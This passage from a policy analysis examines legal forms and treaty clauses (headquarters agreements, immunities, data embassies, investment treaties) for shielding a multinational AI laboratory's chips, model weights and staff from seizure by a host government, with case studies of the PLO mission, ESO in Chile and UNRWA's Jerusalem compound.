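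A treaty organisation has its own legal personality and can usually negotiate immunity from the host's courts. CFG rejects this form for its European laboratory because setting one up could take years. How long this takes depends partly on the number of founders. Forethought cites Intelsat, which eleven governments started under an interim agreement in August 1964, as evidence that small groups agree faster.

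CFG prefers a joint undertaking, a research body that the EU can create with member states and companies. The Good Lobby, a non-profit that CFG commissioned, compared six existing institutions and found this form the best fit. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, is a joint undertaking and was operating ten months after its formal proposal. Joint undertakings can set competitive salaries, although EuroHPC imposed restrictive hiring rules on itself and had only 36 staff by the end of 2023.

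CFG's seven legal requirements include speed, flexible hiring and mixed funding, but not protection from a host government. EU law provides some protection, because a joint undertaking can share the EU's own immunity from search, confiscation and expropriation, and the EU's court can rule against a member state that violates it. CFG wants Britain, Switzerland and Canada as full members, but partners outside the EU would be in a weaker position because they would have no vote in the Council of the EU, which adopts and can amend the founding regulation.

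CFG also suggests that countries hosting computing hubs could finance their own infrastructure. This would make the project cheaper for everyone else, but the host might then own the buildings and chips. If the host later took them for its own use, the partners might have no expropriation claim, only a complaint of breach of contract. The founding documents should specify who owns the equipment in each country, regardless of who pays for it.

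A national company with foreign shareholders is the quickest form to set up, and investors understand it. But it has no immunity, and every power the United States used against Anthropic would apply to it.

Many of the better designs combine a commercial company with an international agency or treaty. Germany's plan put a commercial company inside a zone run by an international agency, and Urenco is a company under a treaty between governments. Another treaty, signed in 2011, covers centrifuge plants in the United States that use European technology. Its parties are the United States, France, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, according to the UK government's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012). Commercial companies can build such plants while the governments settle the sensitive questions.

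A treaty organisation could own an AI project's chips and model weights and hire a company to do the research. The contractor would then be the weak point. The host could not lawfully search the organisation's offices, but it could send an export order to the contractor, whose staff run the machines. To stop the host from getting around the organisation's immunity this way, the treaty would also have to protect the contractor's work for the project.

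### Whether property law protects better than a new treaty

Bostrom argues that investors may have more reason to trust company law than a new international body, because courts and officials have applied property rights for generations, while a treaty organisation for AI would be untested. The influential shareholders he counts on to resist a seizure might also fear for their other property, since a government that ignored one company's rights could do the same to others. He compares these shareholders to the prominent local families that multinationals recruit as co-investors when they build in countries with unreliable courts.

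The Suez Canal Company fits Bostrom's argument. French investors and the British government held most of its shares, so few powerful Egyptians had money to lose when Nasser nationalised it. Bostrom also suggests placing some intellectual property in overseas holding companies, much as the Suez directors moved reserves abroad. He grants that a treaty could be more robust than property law in some respects, and he would add one later if governments could agree on it.

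Property law offers less protection against a host that takes control of a company without taking ownership. Bostrom acknowledges this risk, which he calls de facto expropriation, and points to private defence contractors, which the American government already controls closely. Those contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. An AI company would employ far fewer people relative to its value, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs. If it also made enormous profits, politicians would have a motive and public support for taking control, so the company could have the least political protection when its technology was most valuable.

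Anthropic's influential investors did not prevent the June 2026 directive. Amazon was one of the largest, yet its own researchers' findings led to the order. The investors may have helped end the restrictions after 18 days, but public evidence does not establish whether they did. The directive did not take anyone's shares, so a promise to respect property rights would not have covered it. Domestic shareholders might even profit from excluding foreigners, for instance if doing so won the company more defence work.

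Bostrom's model therefore suits a partner that mainly wants a financial return. A government that wants its own researchers inside the laboratory needs a treaty right to place them there, because owning shares does not entitle a government's researchers to see an AI model.

### What investment treaties add

Investment treaties may also protect foreign shareholders. More than 2,000 are in force, most of them between two countries. They typically require a state to pay compensation for expropriation, including indirect expropriation, and to treat foreign investors fairly. Many also let an investor take the host state to international arbitration without going through the host's courts or persuading the investor's own government to act. If the case goes to the World Bank's arbitration centre, more than 150 countries must recognise the award.

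Coverage is patchy, however, and poor for the hosts that current proposals favour. Of the eight countries that would join the United States in Forethought's plan, only South Korea has an agreement that generally lets its investors bring such claims against Washington. Even that agreement has a security exception, and if the United States invokes it, the arbitrators must find that it applies. Older friendship treaties with Germany, Japan and the Netherlands require compensation, but only governments can bring claims under them. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against this kind of arbitration between an investor from one member state and the government of another, and most members have since ended the treaties that allowed it. A German shareholder in a French data centre would therefore have to rely on French courts and EU law.

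A partner government that owns its shares directly may also fail to count as an investor. It could hold them through a company instead, but it should decide this before it buys, because tribunals often reject claims from investors who restructured once a dispute was foreseeable.

Even a successful claim takes years. Many treaties require about six months of negotiation before a claim. The parties then choose three arbitrators, exchange written arguments and commission rival valuations, and an award commonly comes three to five years after the claim. The host can ask for an annulment, which may add two years. If it still refuses to pay, the investor has to find the host's commercial property abroad to seize, because embassies and central bank reserves are usually immune. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips' oil projects in 2007. The company won an award of about $8.7 billion in 2019 and was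 still trying to collect it years later.

Delay is especially damaging when an asset is growing quickly. Tribunals often value property as it stood just before the taking. If an AI project was worth €10 billion on that day and doubled in value every year, the host would hold an asset worth €320 billion after five years. An award of €10 billion with 5 per cent annual interest would come to less than €13 billion, so the host could pay in full and still be far better off than if it had kept its promise.

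The treaties are still worth using. They discourage smaller abuses that money can adequately remedy, such as a discriminatory tax. An award also gives the partners a legal debt to pursue and a figure to negotiate from, as the frozen assets did after Suez. But the partners should rely on the treaties only to recover part of their money, and on other protections for the model itself.

### Questions for a candidate host

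Before they choose a site, the partners should put these questions to several governments at once and ask for written answers.

- How much electricity can the grid supply to the site, by what date, and whose supply would the operator cut first in a shortage?
- Which officials could stop the project's staff, chips, power or access to its models without a vote in parliament, and how quickly could a court suspend their orders?
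- Could the country's own engineers run the site if every foreign employee left? If not, which other government could run it or buy the weights?
- What would the host earn each year from cooperating, and how much of that would end on the day it broke the agreement?
- Which countries supply its defence, energy and chips, and what did it do the last time one of them asked it to change its laws or break a contract?
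- Will parliament ratify the host's promises before the partners make their first large payment? How much notice would a later government have to give before withdrawing?
- Who will own the land, the buildings and the chips, including any that the host pays for?
- Will the protections cover contractors, cloud suppliers and the staff of partner governments, or only the project's own organisation?
- Which partners' investors could take the host to arbitration, and could the host end the case by citing national security?
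- What property does the host own abroad that a foreign court could seize to enforce an award?
- If the host's safety officials believed that a model was dangerous and the partners disagreed, what would they expect to be allowed to do?

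## Drafting the headquarters agreement

A headquarters agreement turns the host's answers to these questions into treaty obligations. It sets out what an international organisation may do on the host's soil and what the host's officials may not do to it. An organisation created by treaty can sign one in its own name, but a company usually can't, so partners who choose a company would have to put the same protections in a treaty between their governments.

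Governments rarely write these agreements from scratch. They often copy two UN conventions from the 1940s, according to the Union of International Associations' *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988). The earlier of the two, the UN General Assembly's *Privileges And Immunities of The United Nations* (1946), covers the UN's rights in every state that joins the convention. The UN then signed a separate agreement with the United States about its site in New York (United Nations, 1947). CERN has an agreement with each of its two hosts. The Swiss one is the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955). Taittinger's *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (1972) summarizes the French one article by article for the Senate.

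A joint AI project would need a general convention as well as a headquarters agreement, because the headquarters agreement binds only the host. Another partner could still hold up chips at its own port or search a visiting engineer's laptop. CERN lists a protocol on privileges and immunities alongside the agreements with its two host states.

### Legal personality, premises and archives

Legal personality allows an organisation to make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits. If the agreement grants it, the host can't claim that the chips have no owner or that the project has no right to sue. Legal personality does not settle which property belongs to the project, so the agreement also needs a list. The project's legal status should apply across the whole country. France's 1965 agreement gave CERN legal status only on the land it leased, and the 1972 revision extended that status to all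 French territory. An AI project with a rented office or a second data centre would need nationwide status.

Under the inviolability clause in CERN's agreement with Switzerland, no Swiss official may enter CERN's land or buildings without the express consent of the director general or an authorised representative. This forbids a police raid or a surprise inspection, but it does not stop the host from surrounding the site or cutting it off. The protected area can also be smaller than the site. In letters exchanged in 1973, the Swiss Federal Council and CERN agreed that the clause covers only buildings, enclosed land and underground installations, and the French agreement has the same limits. An AI project should mark the protected area on a map and include the substation, the cooling plant and the point where the network cables enter.

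Consent is a weak point because one person can give it. A director general who lives in the host country, and may be its citizen, can come under pressure that the other partners never hear about. Those partners could require a second signature from an officer the host has no part in appointing.

The UN's 1946 draft sought more than inviolability. It would have given the UN ownership of its land and authority over the zone, with the United States giving up jurisdiction over who could enter. It would also have required the United States to provide land for an airport on request. Under the agreement the two sides signed in 1947, American law applies in the district unless the agreement or a UN regulation provides otherwise. Partners negotiating with a powerful host should expect it to weaken their first draft too.

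The archives clause in the 1946 convention protects all documents that belong to the UN or that the UN holds, "wherever located". The Swiss agreement protects the same kinds of document but leaves out those two words. That omission would matter to a project that keeps backup copies in an off-site warehouse.

### Lawsuits, seizure and waiver

Section 2 of the 1946 convention gives the UN and its property immunity from "every form of legal process". Section 3 protects the property from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other interference, whether by officials, judges or lawmakers. Section 3 matters more for seizure because it forbids a law nationalising the property as well as a raid. CERN's Swiss agreement has a similar rule against interference by any public authority.

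A project could argue that "interference" is broad enough to cover an order to lock out foreign staff, but the host could reply that such an order regulates people and does not interfere with property. The partners would do better to name such orders explicitly in the agreement.

Immunity from suit means that people the project harms can't take it to court. The convention therefore requires the UN to provide other ways to settle contract disputes and similar private claims. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity in an employment case, partly because the workers had another reasonable way to pursue their claims. An AI project in Europe that offered no such alternative to its staff, or to authors who objected to its training data, would give judges a reason to set its immunity aside. An independent claims panel backed by insurance would be a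 cheap way to reduce that risk.

The UN can waive its immunity from suit, but only expressly, and a waiver never allows anyone to take its property to enforce a judgment. CERN's council or the council's delegate can waive CERN's immunity from suit. But the head of each organisation has a duty to waive an official's immunity when it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation.

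In Forethought's plan, the United States could make most decisions alone. As host, it could therefore vote to waive the project's immunity from US courts, unless the treaty classed waiver as a major decision. Any waiver should need the support of most of the other partners.

### Imports and exports

The UN is exempt from prohibitions and restrictions on articles that it imports or exports for official use. If an AI project had the same exemption, the host could not lawfully hold its chips at customs or stop it from sending them to another site. But the exemption refers to "articles", so it may not cover technical knowledge that engineers share in conversation.

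The corresponding article in CERN's Swiss agreement exempts only publications, and an annexed customs regulation deals with goods. That suits a laboratory that publishes its results, but an AI project that copied the article would have the right to export its papers and not its models.

### Staff, entry and visas

UN officials are immune from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say and do in their official work. They are also exempt from national service, immigration restrictions and tax on their UN pay. The convention does not exclude a host's own citizens from these benefits, but governments have withheld some of them by reservation. The American delegate objected in 1946 to exempting US nationals from tax and national service, according to the United Nations' record of the debate, and the United States joined the convention in 1970 with a reservation withholding both exemptions. Mexico's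 reservation, which vLex reproduces, denied its nationals the same two exemptions and the currency exchange benefit, but left them their immunity for official acts.

CERN's agreement with Switzerland treats Swiss and foreign staff differently. Both have immunity for official acts, but only foreigners are exempt from tax and national service. Swiss staff remain liable for military service unless they are on a short list that CERN and the government agree on. If Switzerland mobilises, CERN can ask for a staff member's call-up to be postponed, but the government doesn't have to grant the request.

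A headquarters agreement that let the host state call up its own citizens on the staff would leave a serious gap in an AI project's protection. A host that wanted the project's expertise could assign those citizens to a military laboratory without seizing the building. The agreement should exempt key staff from call-up by job title. The founding treaty should also copy the UN Charter's rule that staff take no instructions from any government and governments do not try to give them any.

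Switzerland's promise on entry is stronger than the American one. Swiss immigration restrictions do not apply to the arrival or stay of anyone CERN invites in an official capacity, whatever their nationality. The 1947 agreement between the United States and the UN forbids American authorities to impede officials and delegates travelling to and from the UN district, whatever the relations between the governments, according to excerpts in the Los Angeles Times' *1947 Accord Between U.S., U.N* (1988). The U.S. Code's *United States responsibilities for employees of the United Nations* restates the duty to let UN staff enter and leave for official work in the district. An AI project should ask for the Swiss version, because the United States has still refused some visas and because engineers need to live near the laboratory for years.

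### Disputes, termination and the security clause

| Agreement | Who settles a dispute | How the host can end the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| UN convention, 1946 | The International Court of Justice, in an opinion that both sides accept as decisive | It can't while it remains a UN member |
| UN and United States, 1947 | Three arbitrators | It can't alone, but the agreement lapses if the UN moves its seat abroad |
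| CERN and Switzerland, 1955 | Three-member tribunal, set up as soon as the agreement takes effect | Two years' notice if talks on revising it fail |

The standing tribunal in the Swiss agreement saves the time that parties otherwise spend choosing arbitrators. But the agreement has no deadline for a ruling and no rule about what the host must do in the meantime. The American order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a tribunal would have to be able to suspend such an order within two or three days to be much use. The headquarters agreement would also have to oblige the host to comply with the suspension until the final ruling.

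Two years' notice is reasonable for an office but tight for a data centre, since the partners would need a new site, a grid connection and probably new chips. They could ask for a notice period as long as the original site took to build, with every immunity in force until they have removed the last machine.

The security clause could undo much of the rest of a headquarters agreement. Under Article 26 of CERN's agreement with Switzerland, nothing in the agreement affects the Swiss government's right to take all appropriate precautions for the country's security. Article XXII of the French agreement preserves the same right for France. If Switzerland uses this right, it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree how to protect CERN's interests. Taittinger's summary mentions no such duty for France.

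Hosts have sensible reasons to want this clause, such as safety. The agreement on radiation protection and site safety that the Swiss Federal Council (2010) signed with France and CERN cites Article 26 in its preamble. But the same wording could cover an order to exclude foreign researchers from a model, since the American government gave national security as its reason for issuing such an order to Anthropic.

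No host is likely to give the clause up, so the partners should try to narrow it. They could require any order under it to give written reasons, carry an expiry date and treat all nationalities equally, including the host's own. The clause could also let the host stop a model but never copy or run it. A government that sincerely feared an accident could accept those terms, while one that wanted the model for itself would gain little from the order. In return, the partners could offer a declaration that the host bears no international responsibility for what the project does, like the one Switzerland got for CERN in Article 25.

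### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that holds another state's data under special legal protection. The law protecting data embassies is the closest existing law to what an AI project needs. Estonia set up the first data embassy in Luxembourg so that its government could keep working if an attack destroyed its servers at home. GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg* reports that the embassy would hold ten priority databases, including the treasury's information system and the registers of pensions, businesses and identity documents.

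Ordinary embassy law was poorly suited to protecting servers. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects buildings that a state uses for its diplomatic mission, which means representing the country, negotiating and looking after its citizens. A server room with no diplomats does none of those things. The convention also protects a mission's archives anywhere, but a national pension register hardly counts as part of them. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* quotes Laura Kask, an Estonian lawyer, as saying that her country "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to test the question. An AI laboratory would have an even weaker claim, because training models is not diplomacy and an organisation owned by nine governments is not any one state's mission.

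Estonia and Luxembourg therefore signed a treaty on 20 June 2017. The full text is in the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies' *Projet de loi* (2017), with a memorandum stating that the centre is not an embassy in law and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. The treaty transfers no territory. International and EU law govern it, and Luxembourg's own law fills the gaps. These terms do not support the claim Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, made to Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

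What Estonia did get is still substantial:

- Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, although the treaty presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures.
- Luxembourg must protect the premises as well as it protects its own.
- All data and information systems that Estonia stores there count as its archives, which no one may search or seize.
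- Estonia's equipment and licences are immune from every form of legal process.
- Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them. If links fail, the centre gets the same priority as a diplomatic mission.
- If the two states disagree, three arbitrators give a binding decision. After three months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill any empty seats.

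Estonia or Luxembourg can end the treaty with two years' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it can't identify one, it must guard them as it would its own archives until a legal representative appears. This would help if a foreign power occupied Estonia. An AI project could use a similar clause for a dispute over who represents it, for example after the host had installed its own director.

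The treaty gives no immunities to people, so it would not protect an AI project's staff. It covers equipment only if Estonia owns it and officials from both sides have agreed to it, which would be awkward for a laboratory that replaces thousands of chips at a time. The archives clause applies only to data stored in the premises, whereas the UN's archives are protected "wherever located". Estonia may also use the premises only for the agreed purpose. A host could object that a contract to store models does not permit training them, so an AI project should define its purpose broadly.

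Luxembourg has had little reason to break the treaty. Pension records are of little use to it, and a raid would damage its efforts to market itself as a trusted place for data.

Saudi Arabia has proposed something similar on a larger scale. Its finance minister announced work on data embassies at Davos in January 2025, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. The communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that April and took comments until 14 May, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The draft has three kinds of hub. A foreign government would run a private hub itself, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). An outside company would operate an extended hub under shared oversight, and in a virtual hub an approved Saudi provider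 would host foreign systems under the law of the customer's home country, according to TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia's Global AI Hub Law*.

Saudi Arabia's draft has not become law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. One motive for it may have weakened. Analysts told Computer Weekly that embassy status could help the country obtain AI chips despite American export controls, but the United States dropped those controls and Nvidia agreed to send 18,000 chips without the law in place.

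The virtual hub is the most interesting part for an AI project because it would extend foreign law to machines that a local contractor runs. But the host can amend a national law on its own, so partners who want to use such a hub should also put its terms in a treaty.

### What an AI project would have to add

Model weights probably count as archives under the UN's wording, since it covers all documents that the organisation owns or holds. But no one who drafted it in 1946 had to consider a document that can do a researcher's work. The host might argue that a model is a machine, or that a copy on a contractor's server belongs to the contractor. It could also obtain a leaked copy and claim that it had never touched the archives. A clause could deal with all of this directly:

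> The project's archives include its finished and unfinished models, its training data, its code and every copy of these, except what the project has published. The archives are inviolable wherever they are and whoever holds them. The host will not read, copy, change, delete or run them, or help anyone else to do so, without the council's written consent. This applies to any copy that reaches the host by any route.

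The last sentence is hard to enforce because the partners may never learn about a secret copy. But the host would still be in breach as soon as it used one, and officials who wanted to act lawfully would have to refuse to use it.

Rented chips are a different problem. The 1946 convention protects the UN's property "by whomsoever held", so it covers a UN computer in a contractor's building. It does not clearly protect a contractor's computer that is doing the UN's work. The Estonian treaty does not cover rented equipment either. If a cloud company owned the chips, the host could leave the project alone and requisition the machines from their owner, or tell the owner to switch them off remotely. CERN needed a separate agreement with France and Switzerland on the law for contractors that work across the border on its site. For an AI project, the clause might read:

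> Equipment that a contractor uses for the project, whoever owns it, has the same protection as the project's own property. The host will not order a contractor, its staff or its suppliers to do anything to the project that the host may not do itself.

A contractor could try to abuse this clause by using the project's immunity to protect its other business or to avoid paying its creditors. The host would be right to insist on a register of protected machines and on keeping its normal powers over everything else the company does.

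Deemed exports need a clause of their own, because the UN's exemption for "articles" was not written for conversations between colleagues. One solution is to settle who may work on the project before they start, and then keep export law out of it:

> Anyone the project appoints, whatever their nationality, may see and use its technology for their work. The host's export laws, including any that treat a foreign national's access as an export, do not apply to that use. The host may object to a named candidate within 30 days and must give its reasons to the partners. If the host and the partners disagree, the tribunal decides.

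The United States would resist a full exemption, and its best argument would be the risk of espionage. Urenco's partners lost centrifuge designs through a subcontractor's employee, and a project with staff from nine countries would have many more people to watch. Screening individuals would address that risk better than banning nationalities, because a spy can hold any passport. But the host would have to share intelligence about candidates with governments it may not fully trust. If it refused, the partners could settle for a rule that any restriction must apply equally to the host's own nationals in the same jobs.

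An agreement with the host state may not be enough. American export rules can apply to American chips and software even in other countries, so a laboratory in the Netherlands could need a promise from the US government as well as the Dutch government. The general convention would be the natural place for the American promise.

The last gap is electricity supply. The United Nations (1947) agreement with the United States has an article on public services and an annex on utilities. If supplies fail, American authorities must treat the UN's needs as equal to those of essential government agencies. That is an easy promise to keep for an office complex. A one-gigawatt data centre uses far more power, and in a shortage no government would keep it running while hospitals lost electricity. A more modest commitment that the host could keep in a crisis would therefore be worth more.

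The agreement could instead specify how many megawatts the site will receive, which customers the grid operator will cut first and the minimum notice before a cut. It could also forbid the host to reduce the supply except in a real shortage that affects similar users. The site would need enough stored energy to save its work and shut down safely. Running a one-gigawatt site at full power for 15 minutes takes 250 megawatt-hours of batteries, which is expensive but possible. Luxembourg's promise not to restrict communications is a good start for protecting network links. The project should add at least two cable routes, preferably through different neighbouring countries, and a ban on slowing or filtering its traffic.

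### How national law can narrow the promise

A host's courts and officials apply its national law, so good treaty wording may not be enough. *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2019, shows how an organisation can lose protection it thought it had. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, has its headquarters in Washington. It lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Local fishermen and farmers sued it in Washington, saying that the plant had polluted their air, land and water and that the IFC had failed to enforce its own environmental conditions.

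The IFC's founding treaty allows some lawsuits, so the IFC claimed immunity under an American statute, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. The act gives international organisations the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments. American courts hardly ever heard cases against foreign governments in 1945, but in 1976 Congress allowed several kinds, including some over commercial activity. The IFC argued that the 1945 act had fixed its immunity at the earlier, almost complete level. The court held, by seven votes to one, that organisations' immunity changes whenever foreign governments' immunity does.

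Justice Breyer dissented because he feared that lawsuits would hamper organisations that do much of their work through commercial transactions. The majority thought this concern was exaggerated, because the act only sets a default and an organisation's founding treaty can grant more immunity, as the UN's convention does. The villagers eventually lost when an appeals court ruled in 2021 that their case was essentially about events in India, so the commercial exception did not apply. An AI project that trained its models in the United States and sold access to American customers would find it much harder to argue that a case against it was about events abroad.

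The case shows the danger of defining a project's immunity by reference to the immunity others have. The second article of CERN's Swiss agreement grants the immunities that international organisations usually enjoy, and a project that relied on such a phrase could lose protection if the usual immunities narrowed. CERN is safer because later articles spell out its main protections in full. The case concerned immunity under a statute, so it does not show that American courts will ignore a clear treaty.

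A host can also narrow the promise through legislation. When Congress approved the UN headquarters agreement in 1947, it added that nothing in the agreement would weaken the United States' right to safeguard its own security. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 allows the president to limit or withdraw an organisation's privileges under that act by executive order. American courts will generally follow a later statute that clearly conflicts with a treaty, even though the United States still breaches the treaty under international law. Dutch courts must instead set aside a statute that conflicts with a directly binding treaty rule. Partners comparing the two countries as hosts should consider this difference.

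Before a state joins the 1946 convention, it must be able to apply the convention under its own law. Luxembourg's parliament voted on the Estonian treaty on 14 November 2017, five months after the signing, according to the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023). Partners in an AI project should allow for a similar delay before they pay. The host's law should repeat the immunities word for word, give the project the right to enforce them in court, and repeal or override any conflicting power on the partners' list.

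## Testing whether immunities hold when a host breaks them

Even a well-drafted immunity works only if the host obeys it or someone can make the host obey. International organisations have had treaty immunities since the 1940s, and hosts have broken or got round them often enough to provide some evidence of whether they hold. Most of the cases concern offices and staff. Only one, over an observatory in Chile, involved costly equipment that was hard to move, as an AI project would.

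### The PLO mission in New York, 1988

The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) became an observer at the UN General Assembly in 1974 and opened an office in New York. In December 1987 Congress passed the Anti-Terrorism Act, which banned PLO offices anywhere in the United States from 21 March 1988. The PLO had no diplomatic immunity, and its office was outside the UN's headquarters district. The PLO relied on the 1947 headquarters agreement, which forbids American authorities to impede the travel of people the UN has invited on official business.

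The US secretary of state, George Shultz, said that closing the office would violate the agreement, but the attorney general decided that the act required him to close it regardless of the agreement.

The UN secretary-general had already asked for arbitration, which he called the UN's "only legal remedy", according to the International Court of Justice's *UN Headquarters Agreement/ PLO office* (1988). Under the agreement, each side names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. If they can't agree, the court's president appoints the third. But nobody can fill the seat of a side that refuses to name an arbitrator, and the United States refused. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg avoids this problem by letting the court's president fill any empty seat.

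The General Assembly asked the World Court on 2 March whether the United States had to arbitrate. The court unanimously answered 55 days later that it did, but the United States still did not name an arbitrator.

On the day the act took effect, the US government sued to close the PLO's office, but it promised to leave the office open until the court ruled. Edmund Palmieri, a federal judge in New York, settled the matter 100 days later, on 29 June, by ruling for the PLO. His opinion, reprinted in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988), begins by holding that he could not order the government to arbitrate, as the UN wanted, because the Constitution leaves the conduct of foreign relations to the president and Congress.

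He could, however, interpret the act. In American courts, a later statute overrides a treaty only if the two are irreconcilable and Congress clearly meant to override it. The act mentioned neither the PLO's UN mission nor the headquarters agreement. It applied "notwithstanding any provision of law" but did not mention treaties, although other parts of the same legislation did. Palmieri also relied on the fact that the United States had accepted observer missions for forty years and the PLO's for fourteen. He concluded that the act did not apply to the mission. The Justice Department announced on 29 August that it would not appeal.

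This was a generous interpretation, because negotiators from the House of Representatives had voted 11 to 8 against exempting the mission, so many of them probably meant to close it. Congress could also have passed a clearer law. Palmieri cited an 1884 ruling that protected Chinese workers' treaty rights by reading a statute narrowly, but Congress rewrote that statute four years later, and the Supreme Court then enforced the new version despite the treaty. An American court might likewise protect the partners in an American-hosted AI project against a vaguely worded law, but not against one that named the project and its treaty.

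The government also gave up its best argument when its lawyer conceded that there was no evidence that the mission had misused its position. That concession ruled out any claim under the security reservation that Congress had attached to the headquarters agreement. A government trying to lock foreign researchers out of an advanced model would be very unlikely to concede that the model posed no security risk.

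The ruling also did not limit the host's other powers. In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, who had planned to address the General Assembly. The Assembly moved the debate to Geneva. When the United States refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and his officials in 2025, Abbas spoke by video. An AI project could not move a data centre to get round its host's restrictions the way the Assembly moved its debate.

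### The European Southern Observatory in Chile

The European Southern Observatory (ESO), an organisation of European states, has run telescopes in Chile since the 1960s. In a February statement, ESO (1995) said that a 1963 convention gives it the same immunities as the UN's regional economic commission in Santiago, so Chile's courts, officials and lawmakers must all leave its property alone. In October 1988, Chile's government gave ESO 725 square kilometres around Cerro Paranal, a desert mountain, on condition that it start building its Very Large Telescope there within five years.

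ESO met the condition. In April 1993, with work well under way, a Chilean family sued the state and ESO, claiming to own 22 square kilometres that included the summit. The family were heirs of Admiral Juan Latorre and said their title went back more than a century, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994).

ESO refused to argue about who owned the land, because it regarded that as a dispute between Chileans. It told the courts only that it was immune. Chile's foreign minister publicly agreed, but the judges went ahead. On 28 March 1995 the Supreme Court decided to enforce a lower court's order to stop work. Two days later a court official and police forced their way onto the site, according to ESO's *Violation of International Law on Paranal* (1995). The order also provided that anything ESO went on to build would be destroyed at its expense.

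A judge in New York had upheld a treaty against his own government, whereas judges in Chile overrode an immunity that their government was defending. Independent courts can therefore work for or against an international project, and a minister's assurance offers little protection if judges do not consider themselves bound by it. The Chilean dispute began with a private claim, so before an AI project pays for a site, it should check who owns the land and get the host to promise to compensate any later claimant itself.

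By then ESO had committed roughly 400 million German marks, about 70 per cent of the telescope's expected cost of 570 million. On 18 April, 19 days after the police entered, ESO and Chile signed an agreement supplementing the 1963 convention. It gave Chilean astronomers up to 10 per cent of observing time on every present and future ESO telescope in Chile, and gave ESO's Chilean staff the right to bargain collectively, according to a joint statement by Chile and ESO (1995). ESO calculated that the Chileans' share of the Very Large Telescope equalled 40 per cent of the time on one of its four main telescopes, and ESO would bear the cost.

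The two sides had already initialled these terms in late 1994, so Chile did not win them by using the police. But throughout the negotiations ESO's telescope was half-built and a lawsuit could stop the work, and Vernon's model predicts that an investor in that position will make concessions. ESO's concessions were moderate, and Chile had a fair argument that its own astronomers should share the use of its skies.

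The agreement did not settle who owned the land. The government repeated that ESO was immune throughout Chile and promised to resolve the question as soon as it could. The Chilean Senate ratified the agreement in September 1996 (ESO, 1996), and it took effect in May 1997, according to the Government of Chile's *Promulga Acuerdo Interpretativo, Suplementario y Modificatorio* (1997). The first of the four telescopes began observing in May 1998, only about half a year behind the schedule ESO had published in 1995.

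ESO kept its site partly because Chile wanted it to stay. The Los Angeles Times noted that Chile's lead in southern astronomy would be at risk if the new telescope went elsewhere. Chile was still benefiting in 2005, when a joint fund under the agreement supplied 8 per cent of the financing for Chilean astronomy, a Chilean ambassador said in Innovations Report's *ESO And Chile Celebrate 10 Years Of Productive Scientific Collaboration*. Chile also had little to gain from taking over a telescope that it would have needed European engineers to finish.

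### UNRWA's compound in East Jerusalem

The UN agency for Palestine refugees, UNRWA, had its headquarters in Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem. Israel has annexed East Jerusalem, but the UN considers it occupied. Israel is a party to the 1946 convention on the UN's immunities, which makes UN premises inviolable.

Israel accused UNRWA employees of joining the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. UN investigators examined 19 employees and found evidence that nine might have taken part, and the agency ended their employment. Israel said the problem went much further and that Hamas had infiltrated the agency. On 28 October 2024 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed one law banning UNRWA from operating in Israel's territory and another banning Israeli officials from dealing with it. Israel's Supreme Court declined to suspend the laws before they took effect at the end of January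 2025, and UNRWA's staff left the compound.

In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the World Court what obligations Israel had towards the UN and other organisations working in the occupied territory. In its opinion of 22 October 2025, the court found that Israel had not substantiated its claim that a significant part of UNRWA's staff belonged to Hamas or other armed groups. The opinion also confirmed the 1946 convention's ban on interference with UN property, according to UNSCO, the UN's office for the Middle East peace process. Israel rejected the opinion.

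Israeli officials entered the compound that December, saying they were collecting unpaid property tax, although the convention exempts the UN from direct taxes. The Knesset then tightened its law. By 12 January 2026 Israel had seized the compound, and on that day its authorities entered a UNRWA health centre and ordered it to close temporarily, according to the United Nations (2026). They told utility companies to cut off electricity and water to several of the agency's sites (Daily Sabah's *UN blasts Israel of breaching int'l law after UNRWA site demolition*). On 20 January, 90 days after the World Court's opinion, bulldozers razed several large buildings in the compound (L'Orient Today's *'Unprecedented attack' as Israel demolishes buildings at east Jerusalem HQ*, 2026). By May the government had decided to put military facilities there, according to UN Geneva (2026).

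Israel's foreign ministry said the state owned the compound and that the site had no immunity because UNRWA no longer worked there. UNRWA USA (2026), the agency's American support group, denies that Israel has ever owned the property. The secretary-general replied that the compound remained UN premises and urged Israel to return and restore it, according to Israel National News (2026).

The UN has the stronger legal case. The convention protects UN premises whether or not the UN owns the land, so proof of Israeli ownership would not have justified the demolition. The argument that UNRWA had left is weaker still, since the staff left because of Israel's law. If that argument succeeded, a host could end any site's immunity by making it impossible to work there. A headquarters agreement for an AI project should state that the premises stay protected even if they are empty, for whatever reason,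 until the project gives them up in writing.

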